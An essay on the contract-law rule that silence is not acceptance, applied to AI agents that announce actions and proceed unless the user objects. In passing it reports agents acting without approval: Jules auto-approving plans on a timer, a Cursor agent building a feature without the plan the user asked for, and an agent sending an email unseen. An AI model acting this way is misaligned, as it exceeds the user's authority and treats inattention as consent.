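# Silence as acceptance in contract law and AI agents that act unless the user objects

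## Offers, silence and agents that announce what they will do

In contract law, courts in England and the United States usually do not treat silence as acceptance, so an offer does not normally bind a person who never replies to it. They make exceptions, mainly when earlier dealings between the parties have given silence a meaning.

The same question now arises with software. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions for a user, such as editing files or placing orders. Some AI agents announce an action and then take it unless the user objects in time. For instance, Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan, and if the user navigates away, the plan is approved automatically when a timer runs out, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*.

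The example throughout is an office that uses an AI agent to do its purchasing. The agent writes to the office manager that it will order $500 of toner unless she objects. She does not reply. May the agent place the order?

Whether silence counts as acceptance depends on the circumstances, and judges have worked for more than 150 years to establish which ones matter. Their answers concern a somewhat different situation, so it helps to understand the law before applying it to the toner example.

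### Offer, acceptance and the objective test

A contract normally begins when one person, the offeror, proposes a bargain and another, the offeree, accepts it. Morris's textbook chapter *The Agreement* gives the usual American definitions of offer and acceptance, which come from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a treatise on general principles of contract law for judges and lawyers. An offer is a "manifestation of willingness to enter into a bargain", made so that the other person can fairly think that saying yes will conclude the bargain. An acceptance is a manifestation of assent to the offer's terms, in a manner that the offer invites or requires. Another Restatement rule, which the University of Toledo's *Contracts in U.S. Common Law* reproduces, allows for agreement even where nobody can identify the offer, the acceptance or the moment the contract was formed.

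The important word in these definitions is "manifestation". Under the objective test, courts judge people by what their words and conduct would reasonably convey to the other side, and mostly disregard their private thoughts.

The standard teaching case is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, which Virginia's highest court decided in 1954. After several drinks, Zehmer wrote out an agreement to sell Lucy a 471.6-acre farm for $50,000. He signed it and got his wife to sign too, whispering to her that it was a joke, but Lucy did not hear him. Lucy put the paper in his pocket, arranged the next day for his brother to put up half the money, and then hired a lawyer to check the title. The court held that the agreement was binding because, even if Zehmer had been joking, nothing he said or did in front of Lucy before the signing showed it.

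English law applies the same test. In *RTS Flexible Systems Limited v Molkerei Alois Müller GmbH & Company KG* (2010), the UK Supreme Court held that whether parties have a contract depends on "what was communicated between them by words or conduct", and on whether that shows, viewed objectively, that they meant to be bound and had agreed on the essentials. RTS was building two production lines for Müller under a draft contract that would have no effect until both sides had signed and exchanged copies, which they never did. But they had settled essentially every term, RTS had done substantial work, and Müller had paid instalments of the price. In August 2005 the two companies also agreed to change the delivery plan, which makes little sense unless there is a contract to change. The court held that the parties had a binding contract because their conduct had overridden the signature clause.

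Under the objective test, conduct can show assent, so silence and inaction sometimes can too. In *Vitol v Norelf* (1996), reported in The Independent, the House of Lords accepted a version of this. It held that when one party repudiates a contract, meaning that it refuses to go on with it, the other can accept the repudiation by ceasing to perform its own side. The repudiating party could tell from the context what that inaction meant, but most silence comes without such context.

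### Why silence is hard to read

In *Allied Marine Ltd v Vale do Rio Doce SA (The Leonidas D)*, a 1985 English appeal, one party argued that a stalled arbitration had ended by agreement, and offered silence as its evidence. Robert Goff LJ said that a court cannot infer acceptance from silence alone "save in the most exceptional circumstances". He added that he found it hard to imagine how silence and inaction could be "anything but equivocal", where "equivocal" means open to more than one reading.

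A longer silence is not obviously stronger evidence of acceptance. In *Liberty Insurance Pte Ltd and Another v Argo Systems Fze* (2011), insurers had a defense based on the policyholder's breach of a policy term. They did not plead it in American proceedings, and for seven years they gave no sign that they would rely on it, as HFW's *Insurance/Reinsurance Bulletin* (2012) recounts. The trial judge held that they had lost the right to use the defense, but the Court of Appeal reversed him. Aikens LJ said that silence and inaction are equivocal unless special circumstances give them a meaning. The dispute was about giving up a legal right rather than accepting an offer, but the problem of evidence is the same.

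Back to the office. The manager has not answered the message about toner. Why not?

- She never saw it. She was in meetings all afternoon, or the message went to a channel she does not read.
- She saw it and misunderstood it. She took it for a receipt for an order the agent had already placed.
- She saw it, understood it and ignored it, perhaps because she assumed that somebody else deals with toner.
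- She is still considering it, and has gone to look in the supply cupboard.
- She read it, agreed with it and saw no need to say so.

She has agreed only in the last case. In the fourth, she may well decide against it once she has counted the boxes. But the agent receives no reply in all five cases.

One of Morris's exercises shows how this problem arises between people. Just before April 15, the American tax deadline, a car dealer phones an accountant named Albert and offers him a new Buick for $36,000. The dealer says that if he hears nothing by the end of the day, he will assume Albert wants the car. Albert is distracted, and after the dealer hangs up he spends the day with anxious clients and forgets the offer. Two days later he receives a statement with instructions for collecting the car. Morris leaves the answer to the student, but the general rule she gives strongly suggests that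 there is no contract. An offeror cannot usually word an offer so that a failure to respond counts as acceptance, a rule that English lawyers trace to *Felthouse v Bindley* (1862). Albert received the offer and had every chance to understand it, but his silence showed only that he was busy.

The law treats an unseen message separately, because nobody can accept an offer without knowing that it exists. Morris gives the example of someone who returns a lost dog without having heard of the reward. The finder did what the owner wanted but has no contractual claim to the money. By the same reasoning, the manager's silence cannot count as acceptance if she never saw the notice, even if she would have been happy with the order.

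A designer could easily miss this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent sends 100 purchase notices, the manager would refuse 10 of the orders if asked, and she sees 70 of the notices in time. Suppose also that she objects to every unwanted order she sees, and that unwanted orders are no more likely than others to escape her. She then stops 7 orders and the agent places 93. Only 3 of those are unwanted, which looks like a good record, but all 3 are among the 30 orders whose notices she did not see in time. One in ten of those 30 is unwanted, the same rate as if the agent had sent no notices. A log that records "no objection" for all 93 orders will not show which notices she saw.

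### What makes an arrangement notify-then-act

Call the toner arrangement notify-then-act. It has four parts.

1. A notice, which tells the user what the agent intends to do.
2. An objection window, which is the time between the notice and the action, during which an objection stops the action.
3. A way to object, such as a button or a reply that the system will recognize as a no.
4. A timeout rule, which settles what the system does when the user has not answered. In notify-then-act the rule is to proceed.

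The noon message has the first and fourth parts, but it gives no deadline and no instructions for stopping the order. If the manager reads it at 12:40, she cannot tell whether she is already too late or whether typing "no" would stop the order.

The fourth part turns silence into action, but other timeout rules are possible. A system can refuse, fall back on some default, or keep waiting, and users may not know which rule applies. In the coding tool Cursor, a request to switch into planning mode expires after 15 seconds, and if the user is working in another window, the software tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, according to a reply in the forum thread *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. The user who started the thread had explicitly asked for planning mode. Another user reports in *Wait for Plan mode acceptance by user before continuing* that the prompt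 then disappears and the agent builds the feature without a plan. Treating silence as a refusal to plan therefore let the agent start building, so whether refusing on timeout is cautious depends on what the agent does after the refusal.

### Asking first and reporting afterwards

Notify-then-act falls between two other designs, asking the user before acting and acting before telling the user.

An approval gate is a design in which the agent asks first and does not act until the user says yes. The office agent would ask whether to order the toner, and if the user did not answer, it would not order any. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls this "runtime approval", the only category of control in its scheme that pauses the agent so that a human can decide. A gate does not have to cover every action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends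 human approval before high-risk actions and a timestamped log of each decision. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a version in which fixed rules block some actions and allow some low-risk ones, and only the rest go to a person. An approval gate avoids the need to interpret silence, but work stops whenever the user is away.

An agent that reports after the fact orders the toner and then tells the manager. She can complain or try to cancel the order, but she had no chance to prevent it. How much this matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action, and a report does not bring back a sent email. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that nearly all of them were dissatisfied with one task. It traces their dissatisfaction to a single design choice, which was that the agent sent an email without showing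 it to the student first.

Notify-then-act, where an agent announces an action and goes ahead unless the user objects, is easy to overlook because it falls between asking first and reporting afterward. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role left to the user. At its fourth level, the user is an approver, whom the agent consults about consequential actions. At the fifth, the user is an observer, who can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The manager with the toner message fits neither role, because she can veto that particular order, which an observer cannot do, but the agent will not wait for her approval. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) includes a survey page about an agent that adds a 15-minute review session to a calendar. It asks participants whether the agent should propose the next such task and wait, or go ahead and then tell them.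 The answers cannot show what people think of being told first and having a chance to object.

Some web agents work through a task at a steady pace unless the user interrupts. This design resembles notify-then-act but lacks its most useful part, a notice that marks when an objection would matter, so the user has to watch the whole time. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that on standard tasks with one such system, CowPilot, the agent's own work took 93.1 seconds on average and the human's interventions 23.9 seconds, and that users had to keep monitoring so they could step in. A proper notice should spare users most of that monitoring, provided it reaches them.

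### The other party or the user

The main difference between the legal cases and the software is who stays silent. In contract law, it is the other party to a proposed bargain. Albert and the car dealer have opposing interests, Albert asked for nothing, and the general rule, as Morris puts it, is that an offeree has no duty to speak. When an AI agent announces what it will do, the silent person is usually the user the agent works for.

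The analysis changes if the toner message comes from a supplier's sales system and says that the supplier will send the office $500 of toner unless the office objects. That message is an offer and the office is the offeree, so the rules on silence as acceptance apply directly, even though the sender is software.

In the original example, the message comes from the office's own purchasing agent, which is not proposing to sell the manager anything. If the agent goes ahead, the supplier receives an explicit order and has no reason to know or care that the manager stayed silent. The question is whether the agent had authority to send that order. Lawyers have established terms for this when the agent is human. A legal agent acts for a principal, who is bound by acts within the legal agent's authority and may later adopt, or ratify, an unauthorized act.

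Designers of AI agents often treat approval the same way, as a question of what the user has permitted. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), on a system for running scientific workflows, discusses approval under the heading of authorization. The system's coding agents may edit files in the user's own workflow and data directories without asking. Writing anywhere else in the home directory always requires a yes, because an agent that could change its configuration without asking could alter its own permissions. The agent doesn't rely on the user's silence in either case, since it either has permission already or must get an explicit yes.

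Notify-then-act is for cases where earlier permission does not clearly cover the act and the designer wants the lack of an objection to make up for that. The manager's silence has more background than Albert's did, because she chose to use the agent, may have told it how to handle supplies, and may even have agreed that it should go ahead if she does not answer. But people hand work to an agent so that they can stop paying attention to it. Her silence is therefore more likely to mean that she never looked than silence between two businesses negotiating a sale would be. The agent's general authority over toner does not show whether she saw this message.

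## Why the person making an offer cannot turn silence into a yes

The rule that probably means Albert doesn't have to buy the Buick goes back to a family dispute about a horse and the Court of Common Pleas' July 1862 judgment in *Felthouse v Bindley*. The facts are awkward enough that lawyers still argue about whether the rule should have decided that case.

### The uncle's letter

In December 1860, Paul Felthouse, a London builder, talked to his nephew John about buying one of John's horses. John was about to auction his farming stock. Felthouse thought he had bought the horse for £30, but John thought he had sold it for 30 guineas (£31 10s) and wrote to say so on January 1, 1861.

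The uncle replied the next day. He offered to split the difference, which made the price £30 15s, and to pay all expenses from Tamworth. John could send the horse any time before March 25. The uncle then wrote the sentence that made the case famous: "If I hear no more about him, I consider the horse mine" at that price.

John never wrote back, but he told the auctioneer, William Bindley, that the horse was already sold. According to John, Bindley suggested putting it in the sale anyway and promised to bid for it himself so that it did not go to a stranger. On February 25 John's father watched Bindley run up the bidding and assumed that all was going to plan, until Bindley called out the name of a Mr. Glover. Bindley had forgotten the arrangement. The horse fetched £33, and John received the money. Bindley wrote to the uncle the next day to apologize. The day after that John wrote to him too,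 describing the horse as "the one I sold to you".

The uncle sued Bindley rather than John, for conversion, which means dealing with another person's property as if one had the right to. He could win only if he owned the horse on the day of the auction, and that depended on whether he and John had a contract by then. He won £33 at the trial, but Bindley then asked the full court to throw out the claim, and it did.

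Willes J gave the main judgment. He accepted that John "in his own mind intended his uncle to have the horse" for £30 15s. But John had not told his uncle so, and had done nothing to bind himself. The uncle "had no right to impose upon the nephew a sale of his horse" that John could escape only by writing to refuse. So the letter was an open offer. John could have bound his uncle by writing back to accept, and the uncle could have withdrawn at any time before that.

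Willes J thought John's letter after the auction was probably his first acceptance, in which case it came two days too late. The uncle would also have lost if the letter recorded an earlier spoken bargain, because the Statute of Frauds required written evidence for many sales of goods. Willes J held that a note written after the auction could not affect what an outsider had already done with the horse. A higher court upheld the result in 1863.

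### The case against the decision

The main difficulty with the decision is that everyone involved, except perhaps Mr. Glover, wanted the uncle to have the horse. The textbook writer Koffman points out in *Formation of the contract* (2007) that uncle and nephew were already negotiating and that the uncle had said he did not need a reply. He was not pestering John or exploiting his silence. John apparently meant his silence as a yes, and what he told Bindley is consistent with that. Miller's 1972 article, *Felthouse v Bindley Revisited*, goes further, arguing that against an outsider like Bindley, John's willingness should have been enough without any conduct. An English judge cast doubt on that approach three years later.

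The usual reply is that John's conduct never reached his uncle. Koffman contrasts this with *Brogden v Metropolitan Railway* (1877), where Brogden, a coal supplier, signed a draft agreement, filled in the name of an arbitrator and returned it to the railway company. The company's manager put it in his desk, where it stayed. But the company then ordered coal under the agreement and Brogden supplied it, so each side could see the other acting on the terms. The House of Lords found a contract, though the manager's private decision to accept the draft would not have been enough on its own.

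From London, Paul Felthouse could not tell what John's silence meant. If someone had offered him a cheaper horse on February 24, he would not have known whether he already owned one. John might have changed his mind by then, or never opened the letter.

In a short concurring judgment, Keating J said that a dispute between the uncle and the nephew would "probably" have raised "some difficulty", but that the court had only to decide whether the uncle owned the horse when Bindley sold it. So the decision does not settle everything the two might have owed each other. The uncle might well have lost because of the Statute of Frauds even if silence could count as acceptance.

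The critics still seem right that refusing to let the uncle impose a sale is meant to protect people who do not want one, and that John did want one. The uncle lost because John had not replied, even though the uncle had said that he did not need a reply.

### Whether the silent person may rely on the silence

Offerors can usually decide how people are to accept, such as by letter or by a reply before the end of Friday, but they cannot make silence count as acceptance merely by saying so in the offer.

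The person making an offer can require acceptance by letter because the offeree then has to write only if she wants the bargain. If he could treat her silence as acceptance, she would have to act to avoid a bargain she doesn't want, even though she never agreed to do anything.

An offeror can, however, give up his own protections. One purpose of requiring a reply is to protect the offeror from being bound by a contract he doesn't know about. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co* (1893), a company offered a reward to anyone who used its product as directed and still caught influenza. Mrs Carlill did not have to notify the company before using it, because the company had asked for an act, not a reply. If an offeror can waive notice by asking for an act, perhaps he can also waive it by inviting silence. John could then have ignored the letter without being bound, or held his uncle to the offer.

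The uncle's barrister came close to this when he asked the court whether his client could have refused the horse after writing that letter. On Willes J's account, the uncle was free to withdraw until John wrote back, which suggests that he could have refused. Koffman treats the point as open.

American law gives a clearer answer in section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*. Comment a to that section explains that acceptance by silence is exceptional. Silence or inaction can bind the offeree in these cases:

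- She takes the benefit of services that she could have rejected, with reason to know that the other person expected payment.
- The offeror has given her reason to understand that silence will do, and she stays silent intending to accept.
- Previous dealings, or something comparable, make it reasonable to expect her to speak up if she does not want the bargain.
- She treats offered property as her own.

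Comment a divides the cases where silence counts as acceptance into two groups. In one, the offeree silently takes what the other party offers. In the other, one party relies on the other's indication that silence may mean yes.

John's case fits the exception for invited silence. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) gives the example of a friend who has left her car in your garage. She writes offering to sell it to you for $4,000 and adds that she will assume you accept if she does not hear from you. If you say nothing, you have a contract only if you mean to accept. A New Mexico jury instruction published by NMOneSource similarly requires jurors to find both that the offeror invited acceptance by silence and that the offeree intended to accept that way.

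This exception began more as an argument than as a summary of decided cases. In *Silent Inaction With Intent To Accept*, a section of his treatise on contracts, Samuel Williston admitted that the cases had not formally stated it. He reasoned that if an offer does not mention silence, the offeree cannot accept it by staying silent, whatever he is thinking. But if the offeror has said that he will take silence as assent, silence becomes ambiguous, and the offeree's intention can determine whether it counts as acceptance.

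At least one court had gone the other way, in the New Hampshire case *Prescott v. Jones*. Insurance agents told a property owner that they would renew the insurance on his buildings unless he told them not to. He wanted the insurance, so he said nothing. The agents did not renew it, and the buildings burned down. The court found no contract, because he had never communicated an acceptance. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, quotes its explanation that an offeror cannot "turn the absence of communication of acceptance into an acceptance". That principle exists to protect people who ignore offers, but here it left the owner uninsured because he had stayed silent, as the agents had invited him to do.

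The best argument for *Prescott* is that nobody can check what a silent person intended. In the example of your friend's car, if similar cars rise to $5,000 over the next month, you can say you had meant to accept all along, and if they fall to $3,000, you can say you never got round to answering. You could gain from a rise without risking a loss, at her expense. This worry is fair, and it makes outward evidence such as John's instructions to Bindley valuable. But it seems better to leave the risk with your friend, because she chose to write that sentence and could have avoided the problem by asking for a reply.

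### The rule in other legal systems

The rule also exists outside English law. Article 18(1) of the CISG, the United Nations convention on the international sale of goods, provides that silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance. Article 2.1.6 of the UNIDROIT Principles, a set of model rules for international commercial contracts, contains the same rule. Butler and Mueller (2016), in *Acceptance of an Offer*, read the CISG as making an exception where the parties have established a practice of treating silence as acceptance.

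The words "in itself" leave room for silence to count as acceptance when something else accompanies it. Schlechtriem (1998), in *English Commentary on the UN Convention on the International Sale of Goods*, says that silence may sometimes indicate assent, but that an offeror cannot bind people by adding a term to the offer that treats their silence as acceptance.

Civil-law codes have a similar rule but leave the exceptions more open. Under article 1120 of the French Civil Code, silence is not acceptance unless legislation, trade usage, business relations or particular circumstances make it so. Trans-Lex, a database of principles of transnational commercial law, lists similar exceptions, including a long-standing business relationship in which the offeree would have to reject an offer she did not want.

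The Louisiana Civil Code's *Acceptance by silence* (1984) treats an offer as accepted when, "because of special circumstances", the offeree's silence leads the offeror reasonably to believe that they have a contract. Paul Felthouse might have had a good argument under this test, since he was buying from a relative who had already named a price, and by the end they were 15 shillings apart. But the special circumstances presumably have to include more than the offeror's announcement that he will treat silence as a yes. Otherwise any offeror could create them just by saying so, and the general rule that silence is not acceptance would have no effect.

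### Goods that nobody ordered

Legislators have gone further than judges where the offeror sends the goods along with the offer. The sender hopes that people will pay for goods they already have at home rather than bother to send them back. British lawyers call this inertia selling.

The American statute, *Mailing of unordered merchandise* (39 U.S.C. § 3009, 1970), makes it an unfair trade practice to mail people goods they didn't order, except for clearly marked free samples and goods from charities asking for contributions. The recipient may keep, use or throw away any unordered goods, including the free samples and charity goods, and owes the sender nothing. The sender must attach a conspicuous notice of these rights and may not send a bill or demand payment.

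Under the ordinary rule, the recipient's silence creates no contract, and the statute also gives her the goods. Without the statute, a seller could exploit an exception in section 69, under which someone who uses offered property as her own may have agreed to buy it. Under § 3009, she can open the box and use what is inside without agreeing to buy it.

Article 27 of the European Union's *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011) gives consumers similar protection, and covers electricity, digital content and services as well as parcels. Consumers do not have to pay for an unsolicited supply, and "the absence of a response" does not count as consent. A British regulation, in the May 2024 version reproduced in Better Regulation's *Inertia selling*, adds that failing to respond is not consent to return the goods or look after them.

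This protection depends on whether the recipient asked for or agreed to the goods beforehand. Section 3009 defines unordered merchandise as goods mailed without the recipient's "prior expressed request or consent". Silence after a parcel arrives is not a prior request, so a seller cannot create an order by sending goods and waiting. A customer who did order the parcel cannot treat it as a gift, even if she said nothing when it arrived.

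### Whether the reasons hold up

The usual reasons for the rule are that silence is ambiguous and that people should not have to spend time refusing offers they never asked for.

An offeror can only partly remove the ambiguity of silence. Telling the offeree that silence will mean yes gives her a way to say yes without writing, but she may have other reasons for not answering, such as knowing that the law lets her ignore the letter. Ambiguity also cannot be the whole explanation, because the judges in *Felthouse* found no contract even though they had good evidence by the time of the trial of what John had wanted.

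A letter refusing an offer takes only a few minutes to write, but one person can send offers to thousands of people. Koffman gives the example of a salesman who sends goods to members of the public and tells them he will consider the goods sold if he hears nothing. If silence counted as acceptance, each of them would have to stop what they were doing and answer him.

Economists would ask whether the refusals cost more than the acceptances they replace. In *Transaction Costs and the Legal Mechanics of Exchange*, Avery Katz (1993) analyzed when silence should count as acceptance in terms of transaction costs, the time and money people spend making deals. To express the basic trade-off, let *p* be the share of offerees who want the bargain and *c* the cost of sending a reply.

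- If silence means no, only those who want the bargain have to write. The average cost per offer is *pc*.
- If silence means yes, only those who don't want it have to write. The average cost is (1 − *p*)*c*.

Letting silence mean yes therefore requires fewer replies whenever *p* is more than one half. If 90 out of 100 offerees would say yes, the ordinary rule requires 90 replies, while treating silence as acceptance requires only 10. If the number of replies were all that mattered, the law should treat silence as acceptance of any offer that most offerees would accept.

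But *p* depends partly on the rule, because offerors decide whom to write to and the rule changes which offers are worth sending. Suppose a stationery company spends $1 on mailing each offer and makes $15 on each box of toner it sells. It considers writing to 1,000 offices, of which 10 want the toner. If silence means no, it would sell 10 boxes and earn $150 after spending $1,000, so it does not send the letters. If silence means yes, and 200 of the other 990 offices fail to refuse in time, it sells 210 boxes, earns $3,150 and makes a profit of $2,150. Of those sales, 200 are to offices that did not want toner, and the other 790 offices have to write to refuse.

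These numbers are invented, but the incentive doesn't depend on them: a company that can charge people for not answering has a reason to seek out those who are unlikely to reply.

If silence counted as acceptance, a seller could overcharge even a careful buyer. Suppose an office reads every letter, and refusing a box would take $2 worth of somebody's time. The office would do better to accept the box at $1 more than it is worth to them, and the seller could overcharge by any amount under $2.

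Some people would save time if silence meant yes, such as a shop and a supplier who agree on nearly every delivery. The shop can arrange this by telling its supplier beforehand that no answer will mean yes. Katz (1998), in *Contract Formation and Interpretation*, notes that much economic research on law follows Ronald Coase's insight that a legal rule's effects depend on whether people can bargain around it. The 990 offices have no comparable way to protect themselves from a company they have never heard of. That is a good reason to make silence mean no by default and let people who know each other agree otherwise.

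### The uncle's letter and the toner message

The uncle said he would consider the horse his if he heard no more about it, and the purchasing agent says it will order the toner unless the manager objects. In both cases, the side that wants to go ahead decides what the other's silence will mean, and announces it in the same message that starts the time to respond.

If the manager has never agreed to this arrangement, the agent's objection window, like the uncle's letter, cannot turn silence into acceptance. This is true whether the AI model composed the message or the agent's maker wrote a timer into the software. It is also true if the screen shows "approved" when the time runs out, because the maker chose that word, not the manager. The Jules timer described earlier has the same weakness if a user first learns of it when it starts running.

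An objection window that the agent announces on its own can only limit a permission the agent already has. If the manager has already told the agent to buy supplies costing up to $500, it may order the toner because she said so, and the notice is a useful courtesy that gives her a chance to stop a particular order. If she has given it no authority to buy anything, the notice cannot create that authority, however clearly the agent words it and however long it waits.

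The comparison is imperfect, mainly because the manager engaged the agent. The 990 offices had no connection with the stationery company, whereas the manager presumably expected to hear from her agent. Courts give weight to that sort of history. In *Rust v Abbey Life* (1979), the English Court of Appeal was willing to infer acceptance from a customer's failure, for seven months, to reject an insurance policy she had applied for.

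But John Felthouse was not a stranger to his uncle either. He had discussed the sale and named his own price before the letter came, and his uncle still could not require him to reply if he wanted to refuse. Using an agent shows that the manager wants help with purchasing, but not that she agreed to have her silence count as a yes. Similarly, the test in § 3009 is whether the recipient requested the merchandise, not whether they know the sender.

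The agent's incentives are different too, because it is supposed to work for her and does not earn $15 on every box. It should therefore have little incentive to profit from her inattention, although that may change if its maker takes a commission on purchases. Even without a bad motive, the burden of refusing can build up, because software can send notices with almost no effort, and an agent that announces 40 actions a day gives her 40 things to check.

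It also matters who is complaining, as Keating J recognised. A supplier who wants payment will rely on the agent's order, not the manager's silence, and will not regard the toner as unordered merchandise. If the office complains to the agent's maker instead, the maker may want to rely on the silence, and then the objection to the uncle's letter largely applies.

Finally, the manager may want to rely on her own silence. Suppose she reads the message, wants the toner and does nothing because the agent has told her that she does not need to do anything. The agent then fails to order it. She is now in the position of the owner in *Prescott v. Jones*, and telling her that she should have replied would be a poor answer. A designer who invites people to stay silent should make sure that the agent does what it announced or promptly tells them that it has not. The announcement alone can create that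 obligation, but permission to act has to come from something the manager herself has said or done, which may include how she has responded to earlier notices.

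## Judging whether previous dealings have given silence a meaning

Suppose the purchasing agent has sent the office manager ten notices about toner before this one. Whether her silence now counts as acceptance depends largely on what she did about those ten.

American courts assess previous dealings under section 69(1)(c) of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which the Idaho Court of Appeals quoted in *Vogt v. Madden* (1985). Silence counts as acceptance where, "because of previous dealings or otherwise", it is reasonable to expect the offeree to speak up if she does not want the bargain. Unlike the exception for invited silence, this one does not require her to intend to accept. If she has led the other side to treat her silence as acceptance, it can bind her even when she means to refuse.

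### Course of dealing

The Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that American states enact with small changes, calls such a history a course of dealing. Vermont Statutes Online's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* defines it as a sequence of conduct in earlier transactions between the same parties that can fairly be regarded as giving them "a common basis of understanding for interpreting their expressions and other conduct".

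A single earlier deal does not count, because the previous dealings must form a sequence. Dealings with other people do not count either, although a trade-wide practice may matter separately. Both sides must also have understood silence to mean acceptance, so a supplier's private assumption that it does is not enough.

The Code calls repeated conduct within one deal a course of performance. Ten separate toner purchases would be a course of dealing, while ten monthly deliveries under an annual contract would be a course of performance. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, written for an earlier version of the section, explain that course of dealing covers only conduct before the agreement, though conduct under the agreement may have equivalent meaning. For a course of performance, the Code expressly requires that the other party knew about the conduct and had an opportunity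 to object. This requirement matters for software agents because an agent can place ten orders without the user learning about any of them.

A court uses either kind of history to interpret what the parties did, and then decides under section 69(1)(c) whether the offeree should have spoken up. Neither kind by itself makes silence an acceptance.

### Eelskins, shortening, meal and boots

The leading American case is the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co* (1893). Hobbs had sent eelskins to a whip company four or five times, and the company had accepted and paid for them. He then sent another batch in the same way. The company kept the skins for some months without telling him it did not want them, and they no longer existed by the time he sued for the price.

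The trial judge told the jury that they could find for Hobbs if the company had kept quiet when it had reason to suppose he thought it was taking the skins. Justice Holmes, who wrote the appeal judgment, admitted that this instruction might sound as if a stranger could turn anyone into a buyer by sending them goods, but Hobbs was not a stranger. Based on the company's own evidence, Holmes thought it fair to assume that it would have taken any skins that were fit for its business and over 22 inches long, and that Hobbs knew this. The jury found that his skins met both requirements.

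Holmes described two ways a contract could have been formed. The company may have had a standing offer to buy such skins, which Hobbs might have accepted by sending them. The company's silence would then hardly matter. Without such an offer, the earlier dealings still required the company to act when the skins arrived, and the jury could treat its silence and its keeping the skins for an unreasonable time as acceptance. *Hobbs* is therefore not quite a case about silence alone, since the company also kept the goods.

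Eight years later, in *Wheeler v. Klaholt*, the same court stretched *Hobbs* to cover a dispute over shoes because the parties "were not strangers to each other". As Williston describes the case, the sellers had sent the shoes believing they had a bargain, the two sides disagreed, and the sellers then told the buyers to pay by return mail or send the goods back at once. The sellers heard nothing for more than a month, until the railroad told them the shoes had come back. The court let the jury treat the delay as an acceptance. Williston thought this went too far, because he could not see why the buyers had to return the shoes promptly. He seems right. A failed negotiation means that two people know each other, but it does not show how either of them accepts an offer, as four or five completed purchases would.

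In *Ammons v. Wilson & Co* (Mississippi Supreme Court, 1936), the silent party was the seller. Ammons, a wholesale grocer, bought from Wilson, a meat packer, through its traveling salesman. Over six or eight months he had placed several orders, and Wilson had shipped every one within a week. On August 23 and 24, 1934, he ordered 942 cases of shortening on forms that reserved Wilson's right to refuse. He heard nothing until September 4, when he asked about the shipment and Wilson told him it had declined the orders. By then the price had risen from 7½ to 9 cents a pound. Ammons sued for $658.74, the price increase on the 43,916 pounds he had ordered.

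The trial judge directed a verdict for Wilson. The Mississippi Supreme Court reversed that ruling because a jury could find that, given the earlier orders, twelve days of silence amounted to acceptance. It sent the case back without deciding whether Wilson had accepted.

The court used the first *Restatement*, in which the exception was narrower. The offeree had to have given the offeror reason to understand silence as assent, and the offeror had to understand it that way. An illustration in that *Restatement* closely resembles Ammons's case. A seller has always shipped a buyer's orders within a week. He receives another order and stays silent. If the buyer relies on the order and does not buy elsewhere for a week, the seller has to fill it.

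Wilson had always shipped within a week, so by the eighth day it had already departed from the pattern, a difficulty the court did not discuss. From then on, its silence looked less like a sign that another shipment was coming and more like a sign that something was wrong. Ammons had a stronger argument for the first seven days, when Wilson's silence matched the earlier silences that had ended in delivery.

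In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway* (1919), the Tennessee Supreme Court held that a wholesaler's two-month delay in responding to an order was itself an acceptance. On March 26, 1917, the wholesaler's salesman took an order from Holloway, who kept a country store, for goods that included 50 barrels of meal. The salesman visited Holloway about once a week after that but never mentioned the order. When Holloway asked for the meal on May 26, the wholesaler told him it had not accepted the order. By then, prices had risen by about half.

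This case is weaker evidence about previous dealings than it may appear. In its main opinion, the court relied on the length of the delay, the fact that some of the goods were perishable, and the danger that a seller could hold a buyer to his order while waiting to see which way the market went. The last point was strong because Holloway's order form did not allow him to cancel. The court mentioned previous dealings only when the wholesaler asked for a rehearing, and it did not say how many there had been or how the earlier orders had gone.

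Holloway's case therefore falls mainly under the words "or otherwise" in section 69(1)(c). The New Mexico Supreme Court's jury instruction *Acceptance; when silence is acceptance* (1991) covers "past dealings between the parties" but omits "or otherwise", so Holloway might have found it harder to win in New Mexico.

A federal judge in New York applied the idea to an international sale in *Filanto S.p.A. v. Chilewich International Corp* (1992, reproduced in Unilex, a database of decisions on international contracts). Chilewich was buying boots from Filanto, an Italian manufacturer, to supply a Soviet customer. On March 13, 1990, Chilewich sent Filanto a signed agreement that incorporated Chilewich's contract with the Soviet customer, including a clause that sent disputes to arbitration in Moscow. Filanto had not replied when Chilewich opened a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the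 seller, for $2,595,600 in May. On August 7, Filanto returned the signed agreement with a cover letter that accepted only the Soviet contract's terms on packing, shipment and delivery.

The judge held that Filanto had to arbitrate in Moscow. He said that Filanto should have objected promptly because of the "extensive course of prior dealing" between the companies, and that nearly five months was too long. A United Nations digest of decisions on the CISG, the convention that governed the sale, summarizes the case as "course of dealing created duty to respond to offer".

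That summary omits that Filanto had described the agreement as "signed for acceptance" and was suing on the contract whose terms it disputed. It also omits the evidence the judge gave most weight, a June 1991 letter in which Filanto relied on another clause of the Soviet contract that it had earlier tried to exclude.

The previous dealings also helped Chilewich less than the judge suggested. In September 1989 Filanto had returned three earlier contracts with a letter that excluded the same parts of the Soviet contract. Chilewich claimed never to have received the letter, and the judge put it aside because it related "only to prior course of conduct". This is hard to follow, since he later relied on the prior course of dealing himself. He also did not decide whether Chilewich received the letter, although this mattered. If it did, the companies' history included an objection to the clause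 in dispute, but if it did not, the letter could not have affected how Chilewich understood Filanto's silence.

### When a history does not help

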